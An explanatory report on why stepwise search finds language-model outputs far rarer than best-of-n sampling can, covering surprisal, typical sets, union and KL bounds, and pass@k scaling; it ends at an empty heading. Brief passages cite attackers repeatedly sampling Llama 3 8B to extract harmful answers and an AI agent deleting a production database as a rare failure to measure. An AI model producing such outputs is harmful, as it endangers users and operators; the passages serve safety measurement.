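# How stepwise search reaches outputs that a language model would almost never write

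## What does it mean for a text to be improbable under a language model?

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. People generate text with it by randomly sampling continuations according to those probabilities, and most of the output resembles the text the model learned from. But users sometimes want text the model would rarely write, such as a correct proof of a hard theorem or a program that passes every test. They can search for such outputs without changing the model, using two kinds of method. Best-of-n sampling draws n complete outputs independently and keeps the one with the highest score. Stepwise search builds its output piece by piece, comparing candidates for the next piece and continuing only from those it selects.

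These methods differ enormously in how rare an output they can find. This matters to anyone who wants proofs or programs. It also bears on the AI safety claim that a model trained to imitate people will stay too close to typical human behaviour to be dangerous. Both subjects depend on what "rare" means for a text, and the everyday sense of the word is badly misleading here.

### Tokens, sampling and the chain rule

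A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model that researchers still use for experiments because it takes little compute to run, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Given the text so far, the model scores every token in the vocabulary as a possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. A sampling program draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. The program stops when it draws a special token that marks the end of the text.

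*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) compares drawing each token to throwing a dart at a line of length 1, cut into pieces whose lengths are the token probabilities. The most probable token has the longest piece, but if that piece covers 45% of the line, the dart lands elsewhere 55% of the time.

The probability of a whole text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed from everything that precedes it:

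P(y₁, y₂, …, yₖ) = P(y₁) × P(y₂ | y₁) × … × P(yₖ | y₁, …, yₖ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". This is the chain rule of probability, and it is exact. A text of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36.

Each of these numbers also depends on the prompt and the sampling settings. A French sentence is a rare continuation of an English news story but an ordinary continuation of a request for a translation. Lowering the "temperature" makes likely tokens even likelier. Nucleus sampling keeps only the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to some threshold, often 90%, so a text that contains a discarded token has probability zero and will never be sampled. A text's probability is therefore well defined only once the prompt and the settings are fixed. In this report, the base model is the model under those fixed conditions, before any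 selection or search acts on its output, and we use its probabilities to measure how improbable a text is. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) uses the term in this sense, but many other researchers reserve it for a model that has had no fine-tuning.

### Surprisal, and why every long text is improbable

Products of hundreds of small numbers are awkward to handle, so people usually take logarithms. The surprisal of an event is minus the logarithm of its probability, measured in nats for the natural logarithm and in bits for base 2. One nat is about 1.44 bits. An event that is certain to happen has a surprisal of 0, either outcome of a fair coin toss has 0.69 nats, and a one-in-a-million event has 13.8 nats.

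Logarithms turn products into sums, so the surprisal of a text is the sum of the surprisals of its tokens. Shaham and Levy (2021), in *What Do You Get When You Cross Beam Search with Nucleus Sampling?*, treat it as a running total that each new token adds to. The three tokens above have a total surprisal of 0.69 + 0.22 + 0.11 = 1.02 nats.

Surprisal adds up over tokens, so even a typical long text is very improbable. Suppose a model's output is very predictable, with an average surprisal of only 0.16 nats per token. A sample of 500 tokens, about a page of English, then has a surprisal of 80 nats and a probability of e⁻⁸⁰, or about 2 in 10³⁵. A machine sampling a billion pages a second from the model since the Big Bang would almost certainly never have produced that page again. Yet the page is not an unusual output, because the model had to produce some page, and all but a few of the possible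 pages of that length were about as improbable or more so.

The 0.16 is only an illustration, and real figures tend to be higher. In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) measured the branching factor, the effective number of choices a model has at each token. Its natural logarithm is the entropy per token, which is the average surprisal per token of the model's own samples. On science and engineering questions from the exam benchmark MMLU, six models built on Meta's Llama had branching factors between 1.23 and 1.35, or 0.21 to 0.30 nats per token. For story writing, one model had a branching factor of about 4 before fine-tuning, or 1.4 nats per token. At that rate, a particular 500-token story has a probability near 10⁻³⁰⁴. Both measurements used nucleus sampling, and the first also used a low temperature, so the models' full distributions are probably more spread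 out.

An ordinary sample also contains some unlikely tokens. Aboulalaâ supposes that the implausible tokens at each position have a combined probability of 3%. A 500-token sample would then avoid all of them with probability 0.97⁵⁰⁰, or about 2 in 10 million.

### One text and a target set

The probability of one particular page is therefore weak evidence of whether a model would write a page of that kind. Someone who wants a proof will accept any correct proof, whatever its wording. So we need the probability of the target set, meaning all the outputs that would count as what the person wants. It is the sum of the probabilities of those outputs.

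The total probability of a set of texts can be far larger than the probability of any one text in it. If a model gives each of e⁶⁰ correct proofs a probability of about e⁻⁸⁰, their total probability is about e⁻²⁰, or 2 in a billion. With e⁷⁹ such proofs, the model would write a correct one more than a third of the time. Differences in wording alone can produce this many proofs, since a page with 114 places where either of two phrasings would do has about e⁷⁹ versions. Scoring one known proof under the model therefore gives only a lower bound on the probability of the set of correct proofs, and often a very loose one.

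Yang, Mittal and colleagues define a test Φ that equals 1 if a finished output has the property of interest and 0 otherwise, and they write μ for the probability that a sampled output passes. Their motive is safety. An AI agent might delete a company's production database through countless different sequences of commands, and the operator needs to know how often it does so, whichever sequence it uses. With a billion people running agents, a failure that occurs once in a billion runs would keep occurring.

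μ is hard to find. Summing the probabilities of all the texts in the target set is infeasible, since GPT-2 Small's vocabulary allows about 10⁴⁷ texts of just ten tokens. Plain sampling takes 1/μ draws on average to produce one success. Yang, Mittal and colleagues used importance sampling. They altered the model's weights until the event became common, drew samples from the altered model, and multiplied each success by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the altered one. On GPT-2 Small, for events rarer than one in 10 million, 128 samples per estimate were enough to come within 1.2 orders of magnitude of the true value (a factor of about 16) in 95% of repeated runs, averaged over events. This sample count excludes the computation needed to prepare the altered model. Because the target set is so large, the altered model may produce successes that the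 original would rarely write and miss the ones it would write more often. The estimate can then be badly wrong, and the samples may not reveal the error.

### Typical sets

Samples from a language model need not cluster around its most probable text. *Locally Typical Sampling* (Meister, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. If the coin is tossed 100 times, the most probable single sequence is 100 heads, but nobody would expect to see it.

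| Sequence | Probability of one such sequence | Surprisal per toss | Number of such sequences | Their total probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All heads | 6.5 in 10²³ | 0.51 nats | 1 | 6.5 in 10²³ |
| Exactly 60 heads | 6 in 10³⁰ | 0.67 nats | 1.4 × 10²⁸ | 8% |
| All tails | 1.6 in 10⁴⁰ | 0.92 nats | 1 | 1.6 in 10⁴⁰ |

A given sequence with 60 heads is about 11 million times less probable than the all-heads sequence, but there are so many sequences with 60 heads that about one experiment in twelve produces one. About 97% of experiments produce between 50 and 70 heads.

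The entropy of this coin is 0.67 nats per toss, the same as the surprisal per toss of a sequence with 60 heads. The typical set contains the sequences whose surprisal per symbol is within a small chosen margin of the entropy. As sequences get longer, the total probability of this set approaches 1, however narrow the margin. The sequences in the set are all roughly equally improbable, and the most probable sequence is not among them.

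The standard theorem does not apply directly to language. It assumes a process whose statistics do not shift with position and can be learned from one long sample, and Meister and colleagues point out that a model that can end its text breaks the second condition. A weaker result still holds. As a sample grows longer, its surprisal per token approaches the average entropy of the next-token distributions that the model passed through while writing it. Yang, Li and Holtzman checked this on a fine-tuned Llama model and saw the gap between the two quantities narrow as outputs grew longer. Under the weaker result, two samples from the same prompt can settle at different levels, because one may become more open-ended than the other. How widely real samples spread has to be measured.

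An output can thus be atypical in two directions. *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (2024) calls strings "under-typical" when they are too improbable for the model and "over-typical" when they are too probable. Over-typical strings can be a problem in machine translation. Shaham and Levy cite Stahlberg and Byrne's 2019 finding that translation models often give their highest probability to an empty translation. In their own English-to-French experiment, a search that kept the four most probable partial translations at each step scored 40.8 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations. A search that kept 320 came closer to the most probable output but scored only 11.8.

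High probability is an unreliable guide to quality in less extreme cases too. Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, compared probability with correctness on six benchmarks. Across different questions, the answers to which a model gave higher probability were often correct, but among several answers to the same question, the more probable ones were not reliably better. A target set such as "correct answers" can therefore have any level of probability.

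A set of outputs can lie entirely inside the typical set and still be extremely improbable. For a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, the sequence of 60 heads followed by 40 tails is typical, because its average surprisal per toss equals the coin's entropy. But the probability of getting exactly that sequence is about 6 in 10³⁰. The same may be true of correct proofs. Each sentence of a proof can read like ordinary mathematics, with ordinary token probabilities throughout, even though correct proofs together make up a tiny share of everything the model might write.

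### Measuring how far an output distribution has moved

Selection and search replace the base model's distribution, p, with a new one, q. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures the change as the average of ln(q/p) over outputs drawn from q. If q is a coin that lands heads 90% of the time and p is the 60% coin, it is

0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4) = 0.23 nats per toss,

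or about 23 nats over 100 tosses. Swapping p and q gives a different number, so the order matters.

Suppose q is the base model restricted to a target set of probability μ, with the relative probabilities inside the set unchanged. Every text in the set becomes 1/μ times as probable as before, so the logarithm of the ratio is ln(1/μ) for each one. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms, so it also equals ln(1/μ), which is the surprisal of the target set. For the proofs with total probability e⁻²⁰, the KL divergence is 20 nats.

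KL divergence also appears in training, which reduces the divergence from the training text to the model. A low divergence does not guarantee that the model's probabilities match how people write. Ahmed and Singh (2026), in *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning*, use an earlier bound to argue that even a small error per token can, in the worst case, leave a large gap on long texts between the surprisal of the model's own samples and the surprisal it assigns to human writing. An output that is rare for the model may not be rare for people, and vice versa.

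Plain sampling hits a target set with a surprisal of 20 nats about once in 500 million draws. At 80 nats, the rate falls to about once in 5 × 10³⁴ draws, which is more than any computer will ever make. Which target sets can best-of-n sampling and stepwise search each reach with a feasible amount of compute?

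## How rare an output can best-of-n sampling reach?

Best-of-n sampling can only return a text that the base model wrote in one of the n draws. If the target set has probability p, one draw misses it with probability 1 − p. The draws are independent, so all n of them miss with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and the chance of at least one hit is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

When p = 1/n, this chance is about 63% unless n is very small. It rises to almost 100% if the target set is ten times as probable, and falls to about 1% if the set is a hundred times less probable. Best-of-n therefore mostly finds kinds of output that the base model produces at least about once in n tries.

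*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) uses this formula to show that the chance of a hit is at least 1 − e⁻ⁿᵖ and at most np. Raising that chance from 63% to 99% takes only 4.6 times as many samples, but keeping it the same for a target set a million times less probable takes a million times as many.

### The union bound

A similar limit applies to any set of outputs A, whatever the score rewards. The returned text can lie in A only if at least one of the n draws does. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, a rule known as the union bound. So if P(A) is the probability of A under the base model and Q(A) is the probability that best-of-n returns a member of A,

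Q(A) ≤ n × P(A).

The score does not appear in this inequality, so a better score cannot loosen it. The inequality also holds when A is a set of harmful outputs.

If A contains a single text, the inequality means that best-of-n can make that text at most n times as probable. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, show that if no two texts have the same score, best-of-n returns a text y with probability F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ, where F(y) is the chance that one draw scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) is the chance that it scores lower. A rare text with the top score becomes almost n times as probable. With n = 16, a rare text with a median score becomes about 2,000 times less probable.

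On a logarithmic scale, the largest possible gain is log₂ n bits, so each doubling of n adds one bit. A thousand samples give about 10 bits, and a trillion give about 40. A target set with a surprisal of 20 nats (29 bits) is therefore within range of a trillion samples, but one with 80 nats (115 bits) is far outside it.

This limit is severe for long texts. A coin that lands heads 60% of the time gives at least 9 heads in 10 tosses about once in 22 experiments, but at least 90 heads in 100 tosses only about once in 43 billion. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, studied the general case of shifting a model's output by a KL divergence of δ nats per token over m tokens. They used n = e^(mδ) samples, a number that grows exponentially with length and is about 5 × 10²¹ for a shift of 0.1 nats per token over 500 tokens. For a simplified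 model whose next token depends on a fixed number of earlier ones, and a score that adds up along the text, they proved that best-of-n with this many samples comes close to the highest-scoring distribution within that KL divergence of the model. The difference per token vanishes as the text grows.

Best-of-n can also nearly reach this limit. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) considers texts scored from 0 to 1 and a desired distribution that seldom gives a text more than M times its base probability. With 2M × ln(1/ε) samples, best-of-n comes within ε of that distribution's average score, apart from a loss no larger than the share of the distribution's texts that exceed the factor M. For M = 1,000 and ε = 1%, that is about 9,200 samples. Drawing more samples does not improve the odds of the next one, because best-of-n always samples from the base model, whereas reinforcement learning samples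 from a model that changes as it learns (*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, 2026).

### KL divergence and win rate

The factor of n applies only to the best outputs, so the average shift is smaller. To calculate it, rank all outputs by score on a scale from 0 to 1, so that the rank u of a single draw is uniformly distributed. The best of n draws then has density n × uⁿ⁻¹. The logarithm of this density is ln n + (n − 1) ln u, and the average of ln u over the best-of-n outputs is −1/n. The KL divergence from the base model is therefore

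ln n − (n − 1)/n.

Beirami and colleagues showed that this formula, which many researchers had used as an exact result, is only an upper bound. In their counterexample, a model has two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. As n grows, best-of-n returns the better output almost every time, but the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is nearly exact when scores are distinct and the same text is unlikely to appear twice among the n draws, which is normal for long texts. A pass/fail test creates ties, so the formula can again overstate the divergence. If half of a model's outputs pass, selection by that test alone cannot move the distribution by more than 0.69 nats, however long the texts are.

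Beirami and colleagues also bounded the win rate, which is how often the best-of-n output scores higher than a fresh draw from the base model, counting a tie as half a win. Suppose the model writes n + 1 texts. Best-of-n chooses from n of them, and the remaining one is the fresh draw. Each text is equally likely to score highest, so best-of-n wins with probability n/(n + 1), or less if there are ties.

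| Samples (n) | Largest gain for any output | Upper bound on KL divergence | Upper bound on win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 bits | 1.84 nats | 94.1% |
| 1,000 | 10 bits | 5.91 nats | 99.9% |
| 1 million | 20 bits | 12.8 nats | 99.9999% |
| 1 trillion | 40 bits | 26.6 nats | all but one in a trillion |

A high win rate is therefore weak evidence that an output is rare. If a text beats 99.9% of the model's ordinary attempts, the model still writes something at least that good about once in a thousand tries.

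### Experiments with repeated sampling

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) studied repeated sampling systematically. They drew up to 10,000 answers per problem and measured the share of problems with at least one correct answer. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues from GitHub, an open model solved 56% of the issues with 250 attempts at each, while the best system at the time solved 43% with a single attempt. Small models gained even more in relative terms. But Pythia, a family of small models probably trained on little code, solved none of the problems in the CodeContests programming benchmark, even with 10,000 samples for each.

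Newer models show similar curves. *Blind Spots* (2026) gave models 32 independent attempts at each command-line task and checked every result automatically. With all 32 attempts, the small model Tmax-9B solved more tasks than the much stronger GLM-5.2 did with one. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) ran OpenAI's GPT-5 on a set of very hard mathematics problems 32 times and found that the gains shrank. Going from one run to two raised the share of problems solved by 5.4 percentage points, while going from 16 to 32 raised it by only 1.5.

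The last column below is the share that the formula 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ would give if every problem in the benchmark had the same p.

| Experiment | Samples per problem | Solved with one | Solved with all | If all problems were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues: DeepSeek-Coder-V2, SWE-bench Lite | 250 | 15.9% | 56% | nearly 100% |
| Brown and colleagues: Gemma-2B, CodeContests | 10,000 | 0.02% | 7.1% | 86% |
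| Brown and colleagues: Pythia-160M, MATH | 10,000 | 0.27% | 57% | nearly 100% |
| Epoch AI: GPT-5, FrontierMath | 32 | 29% | 46% | nearly 100% |
| *Blind Spots*: Tmax-9B, command-line tasks | 32 | 55.1% | 84.0% | nearly 100% |
| *Blind Spots*: GLM-5.2, command-line tasks | 32 | 72.8% | 92.0% | nearly 100% |

The real figures are all lower. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, proved that they must be lower whenever some problems are harder than others. Extra samples are wasted on problems the model already solves easily and rarely help with problems where p is tiny.

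### Why a benchmark average rises smoothly

For a single problem, the chance of failure falls exponentially with n, but the share of a benchmark that remains unsolved often falls much more slowly, roughly in proportion to n⁻ᵇ for some constant b. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found both patterns in the same data, which included the Pythia models' answers to 128 mathematics problems.

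The two patterns can both hold because p varies between problems. After n samples, a model has solved nearly every problem whose p is well above 1/n and almost none whose p is well below it. The share of solved problems is therefore roughly the share with p above 1/n. As n grows, this threshold falls, and the benchmark average rises smoothly if the values of p are spread smoothly over many orders of magnitude.

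In the simplest case, p is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The unsolved share is then the average of (1 − p)ⁿ, which is exactly 1/(n + 1), or 10% after 9 samples and 1% after 99. More generally, suppose the density of problems near p = 0 is C × pᵇ⁻¹. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) substitutes z = pn in the average and finds that for large n the unsolved share approaches a constant times n⁻ᵇ. If b = 0.3, halving the unsolved share takes about ten times as many samples. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, such a power law can arise only from this kind of spread near zero. But when attackers repeatedly tried to get Llama 3 8B to answer harmful requests, their success rate rose faster than a power law, which Schaeffer's team explained by the absence of very hard requests in the set.

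The spread of p can change which model looks better. In *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), a test of planning laboratory work with DNA, Anthropic's Opus did better than OpenAI's Sol on single attempts, but Sol did better with ten. Opus succeeded on fewer tasks than Sol, but more reliably. On the tasks about writing laboratory protocols, Sol solved 33 of 50 at least once in ten attempts and Opus solved 29.

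Predicting these curves is difficult because the hardest problems determine their shape at large n. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, made better forecasts than earlier methods by fitting a flexible family of distributions to the values of p and spending more samples on hard problems. But *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows that n runs per problem do not determine the curve beyond n, even with an unlimited number of problems. With 32 runs, a problem with p = 1/10,000 looks almost the same as an impossible one. Any forecast therefore depends on an assumption about problems that the model has not solved.

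Epoch AI tested its own forecast, that GPT-5 would level off below 50%, by running GPT-5 another 100 times on each of ten unsolved problems. It solved none of them. Faulty problems may have caused part of this plateau, since Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* records a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of the benchmark. The plateau was also specific to GPT-5. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 87% accuracy on the corrected problems, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. A better base model can raise p so much that no feasible increase in n would match the improvement.

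A model can also solve a problem every time and still almost never give certain correct answers. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on graph colouring, a task with many valid solutions. All 1,024 answers were correct, but eight draws on the same problem gave only 1.16 different colourings on average. Far fewer outputs will satisfy someone looking for an unusual solution than someone who will accept any solution.

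All these calculations assume that p is the same for every attempt, but it can change if the model sees its earlier attempts. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let models submit many answers to a question within one run. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, resubmission added 25.2 percentage points when the models were told whether each answer was correct, and 9.3 when they were not. The 1/n limit does not apply to attempts within such a run because they are not independent draws from one distribution.

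### What best-of-n needs

Best-of-n reaches the 1/n limit only if the score ranks a hit above the other samples. Brown and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct attempt each of a set of mathematics problems 100 times and then 10,000 times. The share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. But when they used a majority vote or a learned score to choose one answer per problem, the share answered correctly rose at most from 40.5% to 41.4%. Bay and Yearick explain that voting fails because, with more samples, it settles on the model's most common answer, even if that answer is wrong.

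With a learned score, a larger n also gives best-of-n more chances to find a text that the score overrates, as *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) discusses. Suppose one output in a million is correct, and one in 10,000 is wrong but passes the test. Then only about 1% of the outputs that pass are correct, and drawing more samples does not change that share. To find one-in-a-million outputs reliably, a test must let through far fewer than one wrong output per million samples. Proof checkers can meet this standard, unlike most other scores.

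Best-of-n works without access to the model's probabilities, and all the draws can run at the same time. It scores only complete outputs, so it doesn't need a way to judge unfinished text. But a draw with a fatal error in its first line still runs to the end. Epoch AI gives the example of a problem with ten steps, each of which the model gets right half the time. On average, one attempt in 1,024 succeeds, so it takes about 709 draws to have an even chance of solving the problem. With twenty such steps, it takes about 727,000.

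## Why does choosing at every step reach so much further?

Suppose a problem takes 20 steps to solve, and a wrong step can't be repaired later. Suppose also that when all the steps so far are correct, the base model writes a correct next step with probability 1/4. By the chain rule, a complete attempt is correct with probability 4⁻²⁰, or about 1 in 1.1 trillion. Best-of-n sampling needs about that many complete attempts for a 63% chance of getting at least one correct.

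A step score rates an unfinished output, whereas an outcome score rates a finished one. If we add a perfect step score to this example, the search can check whether the solution is still correct after each step. It draws 16 candidates for the first step, keeps a correct one if there is any, and does the same for each later step. All 16 candidates for a step are wrong with probability (3/4)¹⁶, or about 1%, so the chance of getting through all 20 steps is about 0.99²⁰, or 82%. The model writes 16 × 20 = 320 steps, as much text as 16 complete samples. Best-of-n with 16 complete samples would succeed about once in 69 billion tries.

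| Candidates per step | Cost in complete samples | Chance of a correct step | Chance of a correct solution | Samples best-of-n needs for the same chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 25% | 1 in 1.1 trillion | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 68% | 0.05% | 550 million |
| 8 | 8 | 90% | 12% | 140 billion |
| 16 | 16 | 99% | 82% | 1.9 trillion |
| 32 | 32 | 99.99% | 99.8% | 6.8 trillion |

Only a small part of this gain comes from abandoning bad attempts early. If best-of-n stopped each attempt at its first error and started over, an average attempt would last 1.33 steps instead of 20. That would reduce the work by a factor of 15, but the search would still need about a trillion attempts. The rest of the gain comes from starting every new candidate from the correct steps already found. Best-of-n can't combine a correct first step in one sample with a correct second step in another.

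As a result, the numbers of draws needed at each step add up instead of multiplying. Suppose the search draws candidates one at a time until it finds a correct one. It needs four per step on average, so it writes about 80 steps, the equivalent of four complete samples. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (2025) proves a similar result for a text of D tokens, each with an even chance of being right. Drawing whole texts until one passes takes D × 2ᴰ calls to the model on average, or about 21 million for 20 tokens. Checking every token reduces the average to 2D calls, or 40.

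Longer solutions need only a few more candidates per step. To keep the same overall success rate, the chance of failing at each step has to fall in proportion to the number of steps, and each extra candidate cuts that chance by a quarter. With 30 candidates per step, the search completes a solution of 1,000 such steps 84% of the time. The base model would write a correct one with probability 4⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10⁶⁰².

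### The limit on k choices at each of H steps

*Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023) named a simple version of this method blockwise best-of-K. The base model writes K candidate blocks, each a fixed number of tokens long. A learned step score rates each candidate together with the text before it, and the search keeps the highest-rated block. The process repeats until the chosen block ends the text. Below, k is the number of candidate blocks at each step, and n is the number of complete samples in best-of-n.

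The union bound applies to each of these choices as it does to best-of-n, so choosing among k candidates makes any particular step at most k times as probable as under the base model. These factors multiply along the text. A search with H steps can therefore make a text at most kᴴ times as probable, and adding up the texts in a target set A gives

Q(A) ≤ kᴴ × P(A).

Best-of-n can make an output at most n times as likely. One choice among 16 can therefore raise an output's probability by a factor of up to 16, or 4 bits, and ten such choices in sequence can raise it by up to 40 bits. Best-of-n would need about a trillion complete samples to match that, but the ten choices require generating only as much text as 16 complete samples.

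The 20-step example stays well below the upper bound. Twenty choices among 16 candidates could make a text up to 2⁸⁰ times as probable, but the example needs a factor of only 2⁴⁰. At each step, the probability of a correct choice rises from 25% to 99%, a factor of just under 4. The factor can't exceed 4 because no probability exceeds 1. The extra candidates make it more likely that at least one is correct, even at a step where most are wrong.

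The bound on KL divergence adds up in a similar way. Beirami and colleagues split the log-ratio between the two distributions into one part for the first block and one for the rest of the text, and then repeated the argument for each later block. They proved that the KL divergence of blockwise best-of-k from the base model is at most the average number of blocks times the bound for a single choice:

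average number of blocks × (ln k − (k − 1)/k).

For k = 16, each block contributes at most 1.84 nats, so 20 blocks contribute at most 36.7 nats. Best-of-n would need about 2 × 10¹⁶ complete samples for its bound to reach 36.7 nats. The target set in the example has a surprisal of 20 × ln 4 = 27.7 nats, well within the limit. The proof doesn't depend on where the step score comes from, so the bound also holds when the score rewards the wrong things.

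These are limits on what selection could do, and measured gains can be much smaller. In experiments by Mudgal and colleagues, stepwise selection needed up to ten times fewer candidates than best-of-n to reach the same reward. The rewards they used, such as the length of a reply or its helpfulness, are ones that best-of-n can also raise with a moderate number of samples. An exponential gap can appear only when the target set is so improbable that best-of-n has almost no chance of reaching it.

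### Coverage of a step and of a whole text

The steps of a real text are seldom simply right or wrong. A half-finished proof may be sound but not lead to the result, or finishing it may require a trick that the model almost never writes. The ideal step score for such cases is the value function, which is the expected final score if the base model completes the text from that step. When the outcome score is pass or fail, the value is the probability that the completed text passes.

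Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, analysed a search that uses this function. It draws a candidate step from the base model and accepts it with a probability proportional to its value, trying again until it accepts one. The probability of a step under this search is its base probability times

(value after the step) / (value before the step).

Multiplying these ratios along a text cancels every intermediate value and leaves the final score divided by μ, the value of the empty text, which is the probability that an unaided sample passes. The product is therefore 1/μ for a passing text and zero for a failing one. This means the search samples from the base model restricted to the target set, which is the same distribution as drawing whole texts and discarding the failures.

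Rohatgi and colleagues use two numbers to describe why the two procedures need very different amounts of computation. Whole-sequence coverage is the largest factor by which the desired distribution raises the probability of any complete text. Per-step coverage is the largest factor by which it raises the probability of any one step, given the text before it. The computation needed to draw whole texts grows with whole-sequence coverage. If the value function is exact, the computation needed for stepwise search is roughly the number of steps times per-step coverage, apart from logarithmic factors. Per-step coverage never exceeds whole-sequence coverage, and it can be as low as 2 when whole-sequence coverage is 2ᴴ or more.

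One of the paper's examples shows how much larger whole-sequence coverage can be than per-step coverage. A model writes H letters, each of them a, b or c with equal probability, and the target set contains every string without a c. After h letters with no c, the value is (2/3)ᴴ⁻ʰ, because each remaining letter avoids c with probability 2/3. Each acceptable letter raises the value by a factor of 3/2, so per-step coverage is 1.5. For 100 letters, whole-sequence coverage is 1.5¹⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10¹⁷. Drawing whole strings until one has no c would take that many strings on average, while redrawing each c as it appears takes about 150 letters in total.

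Stepwise search can therefore still reach a target set that is too rare as a whole for best-of-n, provided there is a route to it on which no single step is too rare. As with whole outputs, the rarity of a step depends on the total probability of all the wordings that would work. The ratios along a successful text multiply to 1/μ, so a very small μ requires either many steps or a large increase in value at some of them. If no step may raise the value more than 16-fold, a search needs at least 29 steps to reach a target set with a surprisal of 80 nats, since 16²⁹ is the first power of 16 above e⁸⁰.

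One very rare step can still account for most of the sampling. Suppose that one of the 20 steps is an unusual idea that the model writes once in a million tries, while the other 19 each still have probability 1/4. With 16 candidates at every step, the search succeeds only about once in 76,000 runs. If it instead draws candidates until it finds a correct one, the rare step takes about a million draws and the others take 76 in total. This produces about as much text as 50,000 complete samples. That is far less than the 3 × 10¹⁷ samples that best-of-n would need, but at the rare step the search does the same thing as best-of-n.

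A test that shows only whether an unfinished text can still be completed correctly is weaker than the value function, even if the test is never wrong. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* proves that searching with such a test can distort the distribution of solutions. For example, suppose a model writes zeros and ones with equal probability, and a string of D digits is correct if it contains at least one zero. Every unfinished string can still be completed, so the test rejects nothing until the last digit, where it forces a zero if all the earlier digits are ones. The string of ones with a final zero therefore comes out with probability 1/2ᴰ⁻¹, about twice what it would be if we sampled whole strings from the model and kept only the correct ones. This distortion matters if the goal is a representative sample, but not if any solution will do.

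### How long should a step be?

A step can be a token, a sentence or a whole page, and per-step coverage depends on that choice. In the 20-step example, suppose the search applies its perfect score only after every B steps. Each block of B steps is then correct with probability 4⁻ᴮ. If the search redraws each block until it passes, it generates as much text on average as 4ᴮ complete samples.

| Steps per block | Number of choices | Chance that a block is correct | Average cost in complete samples |
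|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 1 in 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 10 | 1 in 16 | 16 |
| 4 | 5 | 1 in 256 | 256 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 in 1,024 | 1,024 |
| 10 | 2 | 1 in a million | 1 million |
| 20 | 1 | 1 in 1.1 trillion | 1.1 trillion |

In the last row, the whole text is one block, so the search compares only complete outputs. Best-of-n is therefore stepwise search with a single step, and Beirami and colleagues recover their bound for best-of-n by letting the block length grow without limit. *TreeBoN* (Qiu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes the same relationship using a tree. Best-of-n is a tree with two layers, in which the prompt is the root and each complete sample is a separate branch. Stepwise search adds layers in between, so many candidates share the same beginning.

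Even a single check halfway through cuts the number of samples needed from a trillion to a million, because the first ten steps and the last ten can then be sampled separately. A single check after the first step would reduce the number only by a factor of about 4, since the remaining 19 steps would still have to be right all at once.

The table favours the shortest steps, but it leaves out the cost of judging. For a solution of 500 tokens with 16 candidates per step, a search that chooses after every token needs 8,000 judgements, while one that chooses after every 25 tokens needs 320. Trying every possible next token instead of sampling candidates would take 25 million judgements with the vocabulary of GPT-2. Very short steps are also hard to judge, because half a sentence often contains nothing that is right or wrong yet. And when the model is almost certain of the next token, most of the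 candidates are identical, which leaves little to choose between. The best places for a choice are therefore points where the candidates differ in their prospects and the score can detect the difference, a condition taken up under *How good must the judgement of unfinished text be?*

Short blocks also let users see output sooner. Mudgal and colleagues point out that best-of-n has to finish all its samples before it can show a user anything. A blockwise search can release each block as soon as it has chosen it.

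The number of candidates can vary from step to step. Quamar, Areeb and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Blockwise Search*, give the example of a budget of 12 candidate blocks for a reply of four blocks. An even schedule draws three candidates for each block, while a front-loaded one draws six, three, two and one. The even schedule has the higher limit on selection, at 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 compared with 6 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 36. But front-loaded schedules did better than even ones with the same total budget in their tests on harmless replies, film reviews and school mathematics, and schedules that put most candidates at the end did worst. The researchers conclude that avoiding early mistakes is more important than refining later blocks. The factor kᴴ limits how improbable an output the search can reach, but it doesn't show which choices matter most.

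### Splitting methods for rare events

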